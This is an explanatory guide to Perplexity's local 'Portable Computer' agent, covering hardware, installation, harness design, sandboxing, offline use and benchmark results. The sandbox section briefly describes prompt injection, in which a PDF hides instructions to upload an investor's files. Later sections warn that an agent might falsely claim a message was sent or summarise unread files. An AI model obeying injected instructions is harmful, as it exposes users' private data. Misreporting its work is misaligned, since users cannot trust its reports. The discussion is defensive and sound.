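A single graphics card must have 24 GB of its own memory; the PC's main memory doesn't count. Popular AI points out that this rules out the RTX 5080, which is very fast and newer than the 3090 but has only 16 GB. Two 16 GB cards don't meet the requirement either, since Perplexity said at the briefing that it wasn't pursuing setups with several cards.

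Popular AI recommends a used RTX 3090 for someone buying a card only to run Portable Computer. It earns a commission on some sales through its links, but the 3090 is the cheapest of the three cards. The calculation above supports the recommendation, because an RTX 4090 has the same amount of memory and only 8% more bandwidth. The 4090 does have much more computing power, so it should process long documents faster.

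The RTX 5090 costs more, but it writes almost twice as fast as a 4090 and can hold a context well beyond the length at which the model starts to struggle. It doesn't give access to a better model in Portable Computer. Popular AI found in September that the card was selling for far more than its original price of $1,999. The card alone can draw 575 W, so an older PC may also need a new power supply.

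A 128 GB Spark makes sense for someone who wants a separate, compact machine that can work on long tasks day and night, or who also plans to run larger models. The coding model Laguna S 2.1, for example, takes up at least 59 GB at 4 bits. On a 64 GB Spark, that would leave less than 5 GB for the operating system, other programs and the context.

The 64 GB Spark is harder to recommend for Portable Computer. It costs $4,999, generates text at a fraction of the speed of a used RTX 3090, and has more memory than is useful for a single 27B model. It may still suit someone without a desktop PC who wants a small, ready-to-use machine, if Perplexity supports it.

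Nvidia's professional cards offer both large memory and high speed. The RTX PRO 6000 has 96 GB and the same bandwidth as the RTX 5090, so it could run the 16-bit version of the model at up to 33 tokens per second. But it costs $16,000, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia raises RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell price to a staggering $16,000*, and few people would pay that for this one app.

These comparisons cover only the price and performance of the hardware. Whether a machine pays for itself depends on how much cloud work it replaces.

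### Which platforms work

Portable Computer has spread quickly beyond the DGX Spark. The table gives the latest reported status of each platform.

| Platform | Status |
|---|---|
| DGX Spark and other GB10 machines with DGX OS | Available since 25 August 2026 |
| Linux PCs with an RTX card of at least 24 GB | Available by early September |
| Windows PCs with an RTX card of at least 24 GB | Available since mid-September |
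| AMD Ryzen AI Max | Available since late September |
| DGX Station | In development in August, no release reported |
| RTX Spark PCs | Expected, but not confirmed |
| Mac | No version announced |

For Linux machines, Tom's Guide specifies Ubuntu or DGX OS, on Arm or ordinary x64 processors. Other versions of Linux may work, but Ubuntu is the better choice for someone who wants an easy installation.

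The Windows version offers fewer models than the Linux version. Popular AI reported on 22 September that PPLX 27B was the only local model available on Windows and that the original Qwen 3.8 27B did not run there. Nvidia says the Windows setup uses llama.cpp, one of the engines that can move data to main memory, so a task that needs more memory than the card has may slow down sharply instead of stopping.

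Support for AMD hardware is a bigger change, because Perplexity had developed the app closely with Nvidia. Popular AI reported it at the end of September in *Perplexity Portable Computer now runs on AMD*. Ryzen AI Max chips have up to 128 GB of shared memory, and their bandwidth of 256 GB/s is slightly lower than the Spark's. That bandwidth limits a 4-bit 27B model to about 19 tokens per second, compared with 20 on a Spark. Someone considering a Spark mainly for its memory should compare prices, though Nvidia's software may still make better use of its hardware.

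**DGX Station** is a much larger workstation than the Spark. It can run models of up to a trillion parameters, so it has far more capacity than a 27B model needs. Nvidia said in August that Perplexity was working on support for it, but neither company appears to have announced a release since. Nvidia also said that a Windows version of the machine was due in the fourth quarter of 2026.

**RTX Spark**, which is easy to confuse with DGX Spark, is a chip for Windows laptops and small desktops. NVIDIA (2026) announced it in June, and the first machines were due in October. Like the DGX Spark, it has a 20-core Arm processor and up to 128 GB of unified memory. HotHardware and Quijano both expected Portable Computer to run on it once the Windows version came out, but Geekzone's report on that release mentions only GeForce RTX PCs and RTX PRO workstations. Windows programs written for x86 processors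 don't always run well on Arm, so it is safer for a buyer to wait until Perplexity lists RTX Spark as supported.

### Installing Portable Computer

Most of the installation is automatic, but a few checks beforehand can save a long download. On a DGX Spark or a Linux PC, the order is as follows:

1. **Check the subscription.** Even purely local work requires a paid Perplexity plan.
2. **Set up and update the machine.** A new Spark starts with a setup wizard. Afterwards, install the latest system software. NVIDIA says that the June 2026 release of DGX OS made popular agent models faster, so an old version may cost some speed.
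3. **Check the hardware.** On a Linux PC, the command `nvidia-smi` shows the name of the graphics card and how much memory it has. On a Spark, it may report that memory usage is "not supported", because the graphics processor has no memory of its own. This is normal, and `free -h` shows the unified memory instead. The command `df -h` shows the free disk space.
4. **Install the app.** Perplexity distributes the Linux version through its own repository for apt, Ubuntu's package manager. The user adds the repository once and then installs the app from it. Later updates can come through the same system.
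5. **Sign in and download the model.** Nvidia describes the local setup as a one-click process. The 17.4 GB download of Qwen 3.8 27B takes about 23 minutes on a 100-megabit connection.
6. **Connect outside services if necessary.** The connectors are optional, and leaving them out at first makes it easier to see what the agent does with local files alone.

A Spark owner who follows general Linux instructions should choose packages for Arm, because software for x64, the type of processor in most PCs, won't normally run on a Spark. Arm's *Build the DGX Spark AI runtime foundation* recommends checking the processor type with the command `uname -m`, which should print `aarch64`.

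On Windows, Portable Computer is part of the Perplexity app, so users don't need to add a repository. They update the graphics driver, install or update the app, sign in and let it set up PPLX 27B. Geekzone lists Windows connectors for Outlook, OneDrive and Word.

The first long task is a good time to check memory use. On a Spark, the resource monitor in NVIDIA Sync, a free companion app for a laptop or another desktop, shows how busy the processor and graphics processor are. On Windows, the Performance tab of Task Manager lists "dedicated" and "shared" GPU memory. If the dedicated memory is full and the shared memory keeps growing, part of the model or its context has probably moved to main memory. Closing games, video editors and other programs that use the card may restore the speed. If not, the task needs a shorter context, which usually means giving the agent fewer files at a time.

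## How a task runs on the device

In the tax demonstration from the launch briefing, the agent looked for avoidable fees in an investor's documents, and the whole task ran on a DGX Spark. Nuñez reports that it kept the graphics processor at full load. The 1099s in the folder usually contain little information about fees, so the agent probably found most of the fees in other documents, such as account statements.

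Perplexity has named the main parts that run on the device: an orchestrator, a planner, a tool router, a scheduler, a task queue and a search index. Its launch post, which Popular AI quotes, also mentions a "subagent LLM", a language model that handles part of a job for the orchestrator. Accounts of the demonstration describe the folder and the result but not how these parts passed work to one another. The jobs in the table are therefore inferred from the names of the parts and from how other agents work.

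| Part | Probable job in the tax task |
|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Reads the request, decides what happens next and writes the final answer |
| Planner | Breaks the request into steps, such as listing the folder and reading each document |
| Search index | Finds the files that mention fees |
| Task queue | Holds the steps that remain |
| Scheduler | Decides when each waiting step starts |
| Subagent model | Reads one document and returns a short note about its fees |
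| Tool router | Passes each tool call to the right program, such as a PDF reader |

### From the request to the result

The request goes first to the orchestrator. The launch post calls it an "orchestrator LLM", so it is almost certainly the 27B model the user has chosen.

The planner may again be the same model. Many agents ask the model to list the steps before it does anything else. For the tax folder, a good plan has one entry for each document, because the harness can't divide up a vague entry such as "review the files".

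The entries then go into the task queue. If the queue keeps its entries on disk, a job can resume after a crash at the document where it stopped. That would suit the Spark, which NVIDIA promotes for agents that work around the clock. The scheduler starts the next step when the model is free. It presumably also starts the recurring tasks that came with the Windows version.

A subagent has its own context, which holds little more than its instructions and the document it has to read. It might read a 5,000-token account statement and return a 100-token note with the name of a fund, its yearly charge and the page number. The orchestrator's context then grows by 100 tokens instead of 5,000.

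Only one local model runs at a time on Windows, so the subagent there is probably PPLX 27B with a fresh context. This saves context space but adds no ability, so if the orchestrator would misread a complicated table, the subagent probably would too. Two subagents could in principle work at the same time, because one pass through the weights can produce a token for each, but on a 24 GB card they would have to share the space for roughly 78,000 tokens of context.

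The model opens a statement by writing a tool call, which the tool router passes to the program that extracts text from PDFs. The agent can also use a short script to calculate a 1% fee on $50,000. This is safer than having the model do the arithmetic, especially when there are dozens of figures to add.

The search index adds little to this task, because the agent has to read the whole folder anyway. It would help more if the statements were scattered among thousands of files. An index records in advance which words or topics appear in which files, so the agent can start with a few likely ones. If Perplexity's index matches only exact words, a search for "fee" would miss a document that says only "expense ratio". A user can reduce that risk by including both terms in the request.

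Once all the notes are in, the orchestrator compares them and writes the list of avoidable fees. The page numbers in the notes let the investor check each fee against the original document.

### A harness for small models

General-purpose harnesses are designed for frontier models that can handle very long inputs, many tools and long plans. Small models have trouble with all three, which Perplexity gives as its reason for designing the harness and the model together.

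Qwen 3.8 27B has an advertised context window of 260,000 tokens, which is the most text it can accept at once, but it performs poorly beyond about 100,000. Past that point, a model may still write a fluent answer but miss a fee in the middle of a long statement.

Perplexity responded first by keeping the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of each context, short. A long prompt leaves less room for the documents, and every subagent needs its own instructions. A short prompt gives less guidance for unusual cases, but Perplexity's extra training of PPLX 27B may make up for some of that.

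The harness also has only a few core tools. Each tool needs a description of its purpose and inputs, which takes up context even if the agent never uses the tool. A shorter list gives a small model fewer chances to pick the wrong tool.

More specialised instructions come in skills, which the harness loads when a task needs them and unloads afterwards. SiliconANGLE describes a skill as a collection of files with instructions and other material, and lists online research, data science and coding among the first uses. The tax task might use the data science skill to compare fees, but it does not need the coding skill. If the model does not load a useful skill, it will attempt the task without those instructions. Naming the skill in the request may prevent this.

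Connectors can take up even more space. Many agents reach outside services through MCP, the Model Context Protocol, in which a server gives the model a formal description of every function it offers. An email service might have separate functions for searching, reading, drafting, labelling and sending. With several services connected, the descriptions can run to thousands of tokens before the agent starts work.

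Nuñez reports that Perplexity converted popular connectors, including Gmail and GitHub, into compact command-line tools, although HotHardware equates the connectors with MCP servers. The model can use a converted service by writing a short command, such as `gmail search "1099"` (an invented example). Command-line tools usually have a help page that the model can read when needed, so the full description of each tool no longer has to stay in context. However, reading the help page takes an extra step, and the model can make mistakes in the command.

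The following budget illustrates the saving, using only assumed numbers, not measurements of Portable Computer. The large harness keeps everything in context, while the small one keeps a one-line description of each skill and loads one skill in full.

| Item | Large harness | Small harness |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 8,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
| Core tools, at 300 tokens each | 6,000 (20 tools) | 1,500 (5 tools) |
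| Four connectors | 20,000 (80 functions at 250 tokens) | 200 (4 short descriptions) |
| Six skills | 15,000 (all loaded) | 2,800 (one loaded) |
| **Total before the task starts** | **49,000** | **5,500** |
| **Left of 100,000 tokens** | **51,000** | **94,500** |

At 5,000 tokens per document, the large harness has room for 10 documents and the small one for 18. The difference is greater on a 24 GB card that can hold only 78,000 tokens of context, where the large harness has room for 5 documents and the small one for 14.

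Even with a small harness, the context fills up during a long job, so Portable Computer also compresses older material. SiliconANGLE reports that it summarises long prompts to bring them below 100,000 tokens. A summary of a statement might keep a fund's name and yearly charge but drop the date the charge changed. If the agent needs that date later, it has to reopen the file. Compression also takes time, because the engine probably has to reprocess the shortened context.

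The last measure is a set of self-verification hooks, which are pieces of code that run at certain points in a task. Accounts differ on what they check. Nuñez writes that they monitor the health of the task, which could mean noticing that the agent is repeating itself or hasn't saved a file. SiliconANGLE describes a mechanism that verifies the accuracy of responses. That is a much stronger claim, because it is harder for a program to tell whether every fee in a report is correct than to check that the report exists. The investor should still compare the important figures with the documents.

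### What Mingbird's tests found

Mingbird, an open-source harness for models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, uses several of the same ideas. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes the harness's design and tests some of its parts separately. The results give some idea of which parts of a small harness matter most.

Mingbird loads only the tools that suit the type of task. In the version that Wang and Huang compared with other harnesses, its instructions and tool descriptions took up only about 774 tokens. Wang and Huang also tested longer tool lists on an integrated graphics processor, a much weaker chip than the Spark's. A 4-billion-parameter model took 1.5 seconds to process a prompt with 19 tools and 5.6 seconds to process one with 256. The test prevented the engine from reusing earlier computation, so in normal use the delay would mostly occur at the start of a new context.

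The checks at the end of a task made a large difference. When the model signals that it has finished, Mingbird checks whether the model has done any work, whether its summary matches the files and whether it has completed the plan. Mingbird also runs any tests the task has. If a check fails, Mingbird keeps the task open and sends the model instructions for what to do next.

Wang and Huang tested these checks with a 2-billion-parameter model on 18 tasks that they hadn't used to design the harness, running each task three times. The average score was 0.861 out of 1 with all six checks and reminders on, and 0.710 with only a reminder of the original task. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.064 to 0.246, so the benefit is clear but its size is uncertain.

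Wang and Huang told the model to reread the task and verify every required file, but giving the same written instruction to three other harnesses did not bring any of them detectably closer to Mingbird. Perplexity's hooks are therefore likely to help most if they can stop the agent from finishing too early. A user can make omissions easier to spot by asking for a table with one row per document.

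To save context, Mingbird cuts long command output to the last 2,500 characters. In one test, this removed the three error messages that the model needed, which were about 4,600 characters from the end. The average score fell from 1.00 to 0.35, and the model wrote three plausible error messages that weren't in the log. Summaries in Portable Computer carry a similar risk if they leave out something that the agent needs later.

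Splitting work among subagents also proved difficult. Mingbird does this only if the plan has at least four unfinished items, including two that a subagent can handle. Given six documents to summarise, the 2-billion-parameter model wrote a short, general plan in all six runs, so no subagent started. A 27-billion-parameter model should plan better, but adding "make a separate entry for each document" to a request about a large folder is still sensible.

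Added features didn't always improve results. On nine tasks, a later version of Mingbird scored 0.126 lower than an earlier one with a 2-billion-parameter model and 0.128 lower with a 4-billion-parameter model. Wang and Huang ran each task only once per version, so chance may explain part of the decline. In one failed run, the model alternated between loading two skills until it reached the step limit, without writing a file. Mingbird can switch off a tool that the model keeps calling in the same way, but that rule didn't cover alternating calls. Portable Computer also loads skills on demand, so the same kind of loop could occur there.

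Wang and Huang also compared Mingbird with three other harnesses, using four models and 18 tasks. Mingbird averaged 0.886, and goose, the next best, averaged 0.631. Mingbird's lead over the next-best harness was 0.55 with the 2-billion-parameter model, 0.13 with a 12-billion-parameter model and 0.05 with a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Wang and Huang wrote both the harness and the tasks, which may have favoured Mingbird. On an outside benchmark with the 4-billion-parameter model, Mingbird scored 0.856, compared with 0.791 for the benchmark's own agent.

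Qwen 3.8 27B is more than twice the size of the largest dense model in these tests. It probably needs less help from its harness than a 2-billion-parameter model does, so Mingbird's checks may not improve its results as much.

### The sandbox

The agent's tools need limits that still apply when the model makes a mistake. A PDF in the tax folder could contain hidden instructions to upload the investor's documents to a website. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a model can't reliably distinguish instructions in a document from the user's own. If the model follows the hidden instructions, the sandbox can still block the connection to that website.

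The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits on files, processes and network connections, and the sandbox is always on. If the sandbox is unavailable, the harness disables the tools. Nuñez contrasts this with open-source harnesses that run commands with the user's full permissions by default.

Disabling the tools is inconvenient, but with full permissions the agent could delete the user's documents or copy private keys with a single wrong shell command. HotHardware reports that a person supervises these commands. That adds some protection, though few people will study every command during a long job.

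Mingbird relies on its own code to check file paths and refuse dangerous commands. These checks are easier to add than restrictions enforced by the operating system, but a script that the agent writes can in principle reach a file without naming its path in a form that Mingbird's code recognises. Operating system restrictions can also cover the script and any program it starts. As a safeguard for permitted files, Mingbird makes a backup before each change and moves deleted files to a trash folder.

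The sandbox can't protect a file the agent has permission to change. An agent with write access to the tax folder could overwrite a statement while trying to rename it. Giving the agent a copy of the folder is safer for important documents. The sandbox also can't stop private information from leaving through a connector the user has approved, although SiliconANGLE reports that external tools don't get direct access to files on the device.

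Tom's Guide wanted more detail about what the agent can access and how it controls those permissions. Users can test this access by putting a harmless text file outside the working folder and asking the agent to read it. If the agent opens the file without asking permission, its access extends beyond that folder.

### When a task goes wrong

HotHardware wrote its article before testing Portable Computer, and the launch coverage describes demonstrations more than everyday use. The following signs are based mainly on how the parts work and on problems with other local AI software.

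**A full context** can be hard to notice because the agent may keep working. It might repeat a step, ignore an instruction from the start of the task or leave some documents out of the result. On a 24 GB card, it may also slow down sharply if part of the data moves to main memory. The best remedy is to divide the job. An investor with 40 statements could have the agent process ten at a time and save its notes to a file, then start a new task in which the agent reads only the notes.

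Running out of memory is a different problem, and on a Spark it can happen even when enough memory seems to be available. NVIDIA warns in instructions for other AI software that some programs don't yet handle unified memory properly. It recommends clearing the system's file cache with this command:

`sudo sh -c 'sync; echo 3 > /proc/sys/vm/drop_caches'`

The command doesn't delete files, but programs may load more slowly for a while afterwards. It also doesn't help when a model has been given more text than it can handle well.

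A job that appears stalled may just be slow. Assuming the model reads 1,000 tokens per second, it takes 100 seconds to read 100,000 tokens, and the agent may show no new text during that time. The resource monitor helps distinguish the two cases. A busy graphics processor probably means the model is reading or writing, while an idle one may mean the agent is waiting for a tool or for the user's approval.

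A busy processor can also mean that the agent is stuck in a loop. The usual sign is that it repeats the same tool call, or alternates between the same two, without producing a new file or finding. Waiting longer rarely helps, but the user can stop the task, check which files are finished and start again with a narrower request, such as "read only the March statement and list its fees".

If the whole machine switches off, hardware is the more likely cause. In October 2026, a user on NVIDIA's developer forum reported a sudden thermal shutdown on a Spark while vLLM was reading a long input. That work uses the chip's computing power heavily, so it can expose a cooling problem that short chats don't. One report is not enough to establish how common the fault is, but an owner with the same symptom should check the ventilation and contact the seller before changing the agent's settings.

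An agent can keep working normally when one of its tools is disabled. In Hermes, another local agent for the Spark, the browser tools show "system dependency not met" if certain system libraries are missing, but the core chat still works, according to NVIDIA's *Chat from the terminal against local vLLM*. Similarly, if Portable Computer's sandbox were unavailable, the model could still answer questions but not open files.

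The model may summarize a folder even if the agent hasn't read the files in it. Before trusting a summary, the user can ask for the exact file names. If the agent can't list them, it probably hasn't read the files, and any details in the summary may be invented.

If all the tools fail at once, the sandbox is the first thing to check. Recent versions of Ubuntu restrict unprivileged user namespaces, a feature some sandboxes need. It isn't clear whether Portable Computer uses that feature, so updating or reinstalling the app is a better first step than turning off the restriction, which protects the whole system.

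If only one kind of command fails, a safety rule may be too broad. An early test version of Mingbird had "format" on its list of dangerous commands, to prevent attempts to format a disk. It therefore rejected every Python script that contained the word, which is commonly used in Python to arrange text. Asking the agent to do the same job with a different command can avoid such an error without weakening the sandbox.

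## Which tools and commands work offline

Portable Computer can do most of its work on local files offline once the app and the model are on the machine. Gmail, Google Drive, Slack and GitHub need a connection, although the local model can operate them. Web search runs in Perplexity's cloud, and image and video generation probably does too.

The coverage describes Portable Computer's tools but doesn't include a test with the network off. Techzine's *Perplexity opts for local AI with Nvidia* most clearly separates local work from cloud work. Perplexity's *What is Computer?*, a help article about the original cloud agent, is the best guide to functions that the coverage leaves out. In the table, "inferred" means that no source found says directly where the tool runs or whether it works offline.

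| What it needs | Tool | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Reading and searching local files | Techzine lists both the file search and its index as local |
| No network | Reading PDFs | The tax demonstration ran entirely on a DGX Spark |
| No network | Shell commands and running code | Tom's Guide reports that both run in the local sandbox |
| No network | Data analysis | Nuñez saw the agent analyse a data file locally |
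| No network | Document creation | Inferred: Perplexity tested its local agent on this work, but perhaps not offline |
| No network | Dictation | Techzine reports that transcription can stay on the device |
| No network | Long-running jobs | Inferred: NVIDIA promotes the Spark for them but doesn't mention offline use |
| No network | Scheduled jobs | Inferred: the scheduler is on the device |
| Local model and a network | Gmail, Google Drive, Slack, GitHub | The services are online, and Perplexity's cloud may also play a part |
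| Perplexity's cloud | Web search and browser use | Techzine lists both as cloud work |
| Perplexity's cloud | Image and video generation | Inferred: Computer uses cloud models, and no local generator was found |

### Local tools that can still fail

A shell command works offline only if the program it starts doesn't need an internet connection. Offline, the agent can list a folder or search a file for a word, but it can't download a web page with `curl` or install software with `apt`. Git, which developers use to track changes to code, can save a change on the machine but needs a connection to send it to GitHub.

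Code can also fail offline. To create a Word file, the agent will probably write a short Python script that relies on an extra software package. If the package isn't on the machine, the agent may try to download it and fail. Plain text and CSV files are safer because Python can write them without extra packages. Users who expect to work offline can prepare by creating one file of each type they need while the machine is still connected.

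Dictation needs its own speech model on the disk. HotHardware reports that the installer downloads everything at once, which should include this model. Dictating one sentence before disconnecting is an easy way to check.

A long job can run offline if every step is local. If even one step needs a web search, the agent may stop there and wait. Adding "use only the files in this folder" to the request makes that less likely.

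Image and video generation is the least certain entry in the table. *5 Key Tasks for Perplexity Computer in 2026* names Nano Banana for images and Veo 3.1 for video in the cloud version. Both are Google models that run in data centres. A DGX Spark can run other video models, such as LTX 2.5, but NVIDIA presents them separately from Portable Computer. Charts are more certain because the agent can draw them with ordinary code.

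### Connectors

In the cloud version of Computer, the user opens a panel, selects Connectors and enables each service. Portable Computer probably works similarly, but with far fewer services. Perplexity advertises hundreds of connectors for Computer, while the launch coverage of Portable Computer mentions four. Geekzone also lists Outlook, OneDrive and Word for Windows.

Connectors can't fetch or send anything without a network, but the agent can still work on copies already on the disk. NVIDIA suggests using the GitHub connector to sort pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and correct outdated documentation. With a copy of the project on the machine, the agent could correct the documentation offline, but it couldn't see the current pull requests or open a new one.

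Files from Google Drive and OneDrive are available offline only if the user has downloaded them. A file can appear in a synced folder while its contents are stored only online, so users may want to check a few important files by opening them after disconnecting. If the user has saved a Gmail message as a file, the agent can draft a reply offline and save it for later.

Word may be an exception. Tom's Hardware reports that the Windows version supports local MCP servers, which connect the agent to desktop programs on the same PC. Such a connection could work offline if the program does. It isn't clear whether the Word connector uses the desktop program or Microsoft's online service.

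The sources also don't make clear whether connector traffic passes through Perplexity. Nuñez describes the connectors as part of the package on the device, while Techzine lists connected applications among the work that Portable Computer can send to the cloud. Both could be right if the agent runs the command locally but Perplexity's servers manage the connection to the service. Perplexity would then also handle the data that the user sends to Slack or Gmail.

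A Linux user can run `sudo resolvectl monitor` to see which domain names programs look up. Closing Slack and the browser first avoids confusion, because they look up the same names. If `slack.com` appears just as the agent posts a message, the machine is probably contacting Slack directly. If only Perplexity's domains appear, the message may be going through Perplexity. Some programs look up names in other ways, so a missing name doesn't prove that the machine didn't contact that domain.

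### The Slack demonstration

In the Slack demonstration at the launch briefing, Nate Kupp played the startup founder. The data, in a CSV file (a plain-text table), showed how far new users got through a series of steps. NVIDIA describes a similar task, in which the agent looks for where users drop out between installing a product and completing their first task.

Neither account lists the agent's individual actions, but such a task would probably work as in this invented example. Suppose the file has 10,000 rows, one for each person who installed the product, with their email address and the date of each step they took.

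1. **The agent reads the column names and a few rows.** It shouldn't read the whole file into its context. At 30 tokens per row, the file would take up 300,000 tokens, more than the model's advertised context window.
2. **The agent writes and runs a script.** The script finds that 7,000 people created an account, 2,800 connected their data and 2,100 completed a first task.
3. **The model interprets the numbers.** The largest loss is the 4,200 people who created an account but never connected their data, or 60% of those with an account.
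4. **The model writes a short message.** The agent can save it to disk as well.
5. **The agent posts the message through the Slack connector.** This is the only step that needs a network, and the only one that fails without it.

The message leaves the machine, along with the channel's name or ID and the credentials that identify the user's Slack account. Everyone in the channel can read the message. The CSV file stays on the machine unless the agent attaches it.

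The message could still reveal personal data. If the agent illustrates its finding with three typical users, it may include their email addresses. The founder can prevent most of this by asking for totals only and reading the message before the agent posts it.

The accounts of the demonstration don't describe what the agent does without a connection. It might report an error, keep trying or wrongly report that it has posted the message. Splitting the job into two tasks avoids this problem. The first analyses the file and saves the message, and the second posts it once the machine is back online. If the connection drops during posting, the founder should check the channel before trying again, because Slack may already have received the message.

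### Which commands carry over from Computer

People mainly use Computer by describing a task in ordinary language. Perplexity's help article lists no slash commands (short commands such as `/help` that many other agents accept), and none were found for Portable Computer either. Typing a slash in the task field is a quick way to check, since apps with slash commands often show a menu of them.

| Feature of Computer | In Portable Computer | Offline |
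|---|---|---|
| Describing a task in words | Yes | Yes |
| Slash commands | Not found | Unknown |
| Built-in skills | Yes, including research, data science and coding | All except online research |
| Custom skills | Not found | Should work if available |
| Scheduled tasks | Yes, reported for Windows | Probably, if the task itself is local |
| Tasks triggered by an email or a flight change | Not found | No |
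| Memory shared across sessions and devices | Not found | Unknown |

Computer can combine several skills in one job, according to a copy of a Perplexity help article. For example, it can collect information with its Research skill and turn the results into a presentation with its Slides skill. SiliconANGLE doesn't mention a slides skill among Portable Computer's first skills.

Computer also lets users create their own skills by describing the work in a conversation. If these skills don't appear in Portable Computer, a user can save the instructions as a text file and ask the agent to read it at the start of a task. This takes up some context but works offline.

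Both versions offer scheduled tasks but run them in different places. Computer runs them in the cloud, so they continue while the user's laptop is closed, as a copy of Perplexity's *Scheduled Tasks in Computer* explains. A local task needs the user's machine to be on and awake, so someone who schedules a report for 6 a.m. should turn off automatic sleep. A task that summarises new files in a folder should work offline, but a morning summary of Gmail can't.

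The local app's interface is a poor guide to what works offline. Kupp says the app has the "exact same UI". TechSpot's *Perplexity and Nvidia launch "Portable Computer," a local AI agent* also reports this, and the credit counter in the tax demonstration supports it. But the functions aren't necessarily the same. Tom's Hardware lists scheduled tasks as new in the Windows version, three weeks after the launch, although Computer already had them. A button in Portable Computer may also start work that needs the cloud.

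### Sign-in, downloads and updates

The first sign-in needs a connection, but no source found explains how often Portable Computer checks the subscription afterwards. Many apps store proof of the sign-in on the device and renew it from time to time, so they can work offline for days or weeks and then suddenly ask the user to sign in again.

The safest approach before a trip is to open the app while connected, run a short local task and stay signed in, because signing back in will need a network. It is unclear what happens if the subscription renews or expires while the machine is offline.

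According to Tom's Hardware, the model needs a connection only for the download, which Windows users start from a menu in the app. Users who delete the model to free up space just before going offline can't download it again until they reconnect, and a large update started at that point might not finish.

An offline machine also misses app updates, including any security fixes for the sandbox. The reports found do not cover whether Portable Computer refuses to run when it is out of date.

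The DGX Spark itself can be difficult to use offline. On Nvidia's developer forum, one user complained that they could not get past the Wi-Fi screen during the first start. Another, who had to keep a Spark permanently disconnected after its first start, asked for an official way to get Nvidia's drivers and other system software offline.

Portable Computer is therefore better suited to a machine that is sometimes offline than to one that must never connect. For a permanently isolated machine, an open-source agent with a downloaded copy of Qwen 3.8 27B is safer because it can run without a subscription check, but the user would have to set up the sandbox and the model server separately.

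### Testing the tools offline

The test takes about an hour, most of it waiting. It needs a folder with twenty text files, a few PDFs and a small CSV file.

To test the requests in the table offline, readers can first run each one once with the network on, so the app can download anything it still needs. They can then close the app, unplug the network cable, turn off Wi-Fi and try to open a website they haven't visited recently to check that the machine is offline. Someone who normally controls a Spark from a laptop may need to connect a screen and keyboard before taking the Spark offline, because the laptop will probably lose its connection to it.

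| Tool | Request with the network off | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Open the app and ask a question, then restart the machine and do it again | The model answers both times |
| File search | Ask which text file contains an unusual word that you put in one of them | The agent names the right file |
| PDF reading | Ask for a particular figure from one of the PDFs | The figure and page number are right |
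| Shell commands | Ask for the free disk space | The answer matches the system's own figure |
| Running code | Ask for a Python script that calculates the SHA-256 checksum of a file, here called `report.txt` | The result matches the output of `sha256sum report.txt` on Linux or `certutil -hashfile report.txt SHA256` on Windows |
| Data analysis | Ask for the average of one column in the CSV file | A spreadsheet gives the same number |
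| Document creation | Ask for a Word document with a heading and a table | The file opens and contains both |
| Dictation | Dictate two sentences | The text appears with few errors |
| Scheduled job | Schedule a task for ten minutes later that writes the time to a file | The file appears on time |
| Long-running job | Ask for a separate summary of each of the twenty text files | All twenty summaries exist and match their files |
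| Gmail and Slack | Ask the agent to send a short message to yourself | The agent reports the failure and keeps the draft |
| Google Drive and GitHub | Ask for the contents of a file that exists only online | The agent reports that it can't reach the file |
| Web search | Ask for today's main news story | The agent reports that it can't search |
| Image and video generation | Ask for a photo-like picture of a red bicycle, then a short video of it | The agent reports that it can't make them, or produces real files |

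The checksum is a good test of whether the agent can run code because a model can't guess such a long string. If it matches, the agent must have run a program. The agent passes the tests of online tools if it reports that they failed. An invented headline, or a false claim that a message was sent, is worse than an error because the user may not notice it.

If a local tool fails offline but works when the user reconnects and repeats the request, it may have been missing a software package, or it may depend on the cloud. Repeating the request offline again helps tell these apart, because a package the agent installed while connected may still be there.

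This test doesn't measure how long the sign-in lasts. Someone who plans to spend two weeks without a connection should first leave the machine offline for that long and open the app every few days to check that it is still signed in.

After reconnecting, a user can sign in to the same Perplexity account on a phone and look at the task history. If the offline tasks appear there, the app has uploaded at least their titles, and possibly the requests and results.

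## Which tasks the local model can and cannot do

The local model works well for web research and for tasks involving a few documents at a time. It is clearly worse than the best cloud models at long technical jobs, such as repairing a broken software project from the command line, and it usually takes several times as long.

The only published measurements of Portable Computer itself come from Perplexity. Independent tests cover the Qwen model inside it, running in other harnesses.

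### What each benchmark tests

Perplexity reported results on four benchmarks. One of them, the **Local Knowledge Work Bench**, is Perplexity's own set of 53 tasks in deep research, financial analysis and document creation. It is the closest of the four to the office work most people will give the agent.

OpenAI's BrowseComp benchmark consists of questions whose short answers are hard to find but easy to check. A question might give a few vague clues about a scientific article's authors, and the agent has to find the one article that fits them all. Perplexity ran 1,266 of these questions, according to Build Fast with AI's *Perplexity Portable Computer Review* (2026). Answering them requires web access, so BrowseComp doesn't measure offline ability, even when the model runs on a DGX Spark. The deep research tasks in Perplexity's own benchmark probably need the web too.

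**ParseBench** tests how accurately a system turns complicated pages into text and data that an agent can use. It contains about 2,000 pages from business documents, all checked by people, and scores five abilities separately (*ParseBench*, 2026). Perplexity used a version called ParseBench-100, presumably a sample of 100 pages.

**Terminal-Bench 2.1** has 89 command-line tasks in software engineering, system administration, data processing, model training and security. One example from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) requires the agent to train a small model on Yelp reviews. The model must fit in a file under 150 MB and reach at least 62% accuracy on reviews the agent hasn't seen. An agent gets credit for a task only if its work passes every test.

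### Perplexity's results

Perplexity compared Portable Computer's harness with two open-source ones, Pi and Hermes, on three of the benchmarks. The table lists Perplexity's harness as "Computer". All three harnesses ran Qwen 3.8 27B on the Local Knowledge Work Bench, and presumably on the other two benchmarks as well.

| Benchmark | Computer | Pi | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Knowledge Work Bench | 82.6% | 77.6% | 74.0% |
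| BrowseComp | 66.7% | 50.2% | 43.9% |
| ParseBench-100 | 65.1% | 13.9% | 34.6% |

With PPLX 27B in place of the original Qwen model, Computer scored 85.4% on the Local Knowledge Work Bench.

Computer also used 51% less time and 70% fewer tokens than Pi on BrowseComp, according to a MarkTechPost article that gmagazine republished. Some of that lead may come from Perplexity's search engine rather than the harness. The coverage doesn't mention whether Pi and Hermes also used that search engine.

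The widest gaps between harnesses are on ParseBench-100, where a model that can read images scored 13.9% in Pi and 65.1% in Computer. A better prompt alone would not explain that difference. Most likely, Pi gave the model only the text it could extract from each page, while Computer also supplied the page as an image or used a text-recognition tool. If so, Portable Computer may be able to read scanned documents, which the launch coverage did not make clear.

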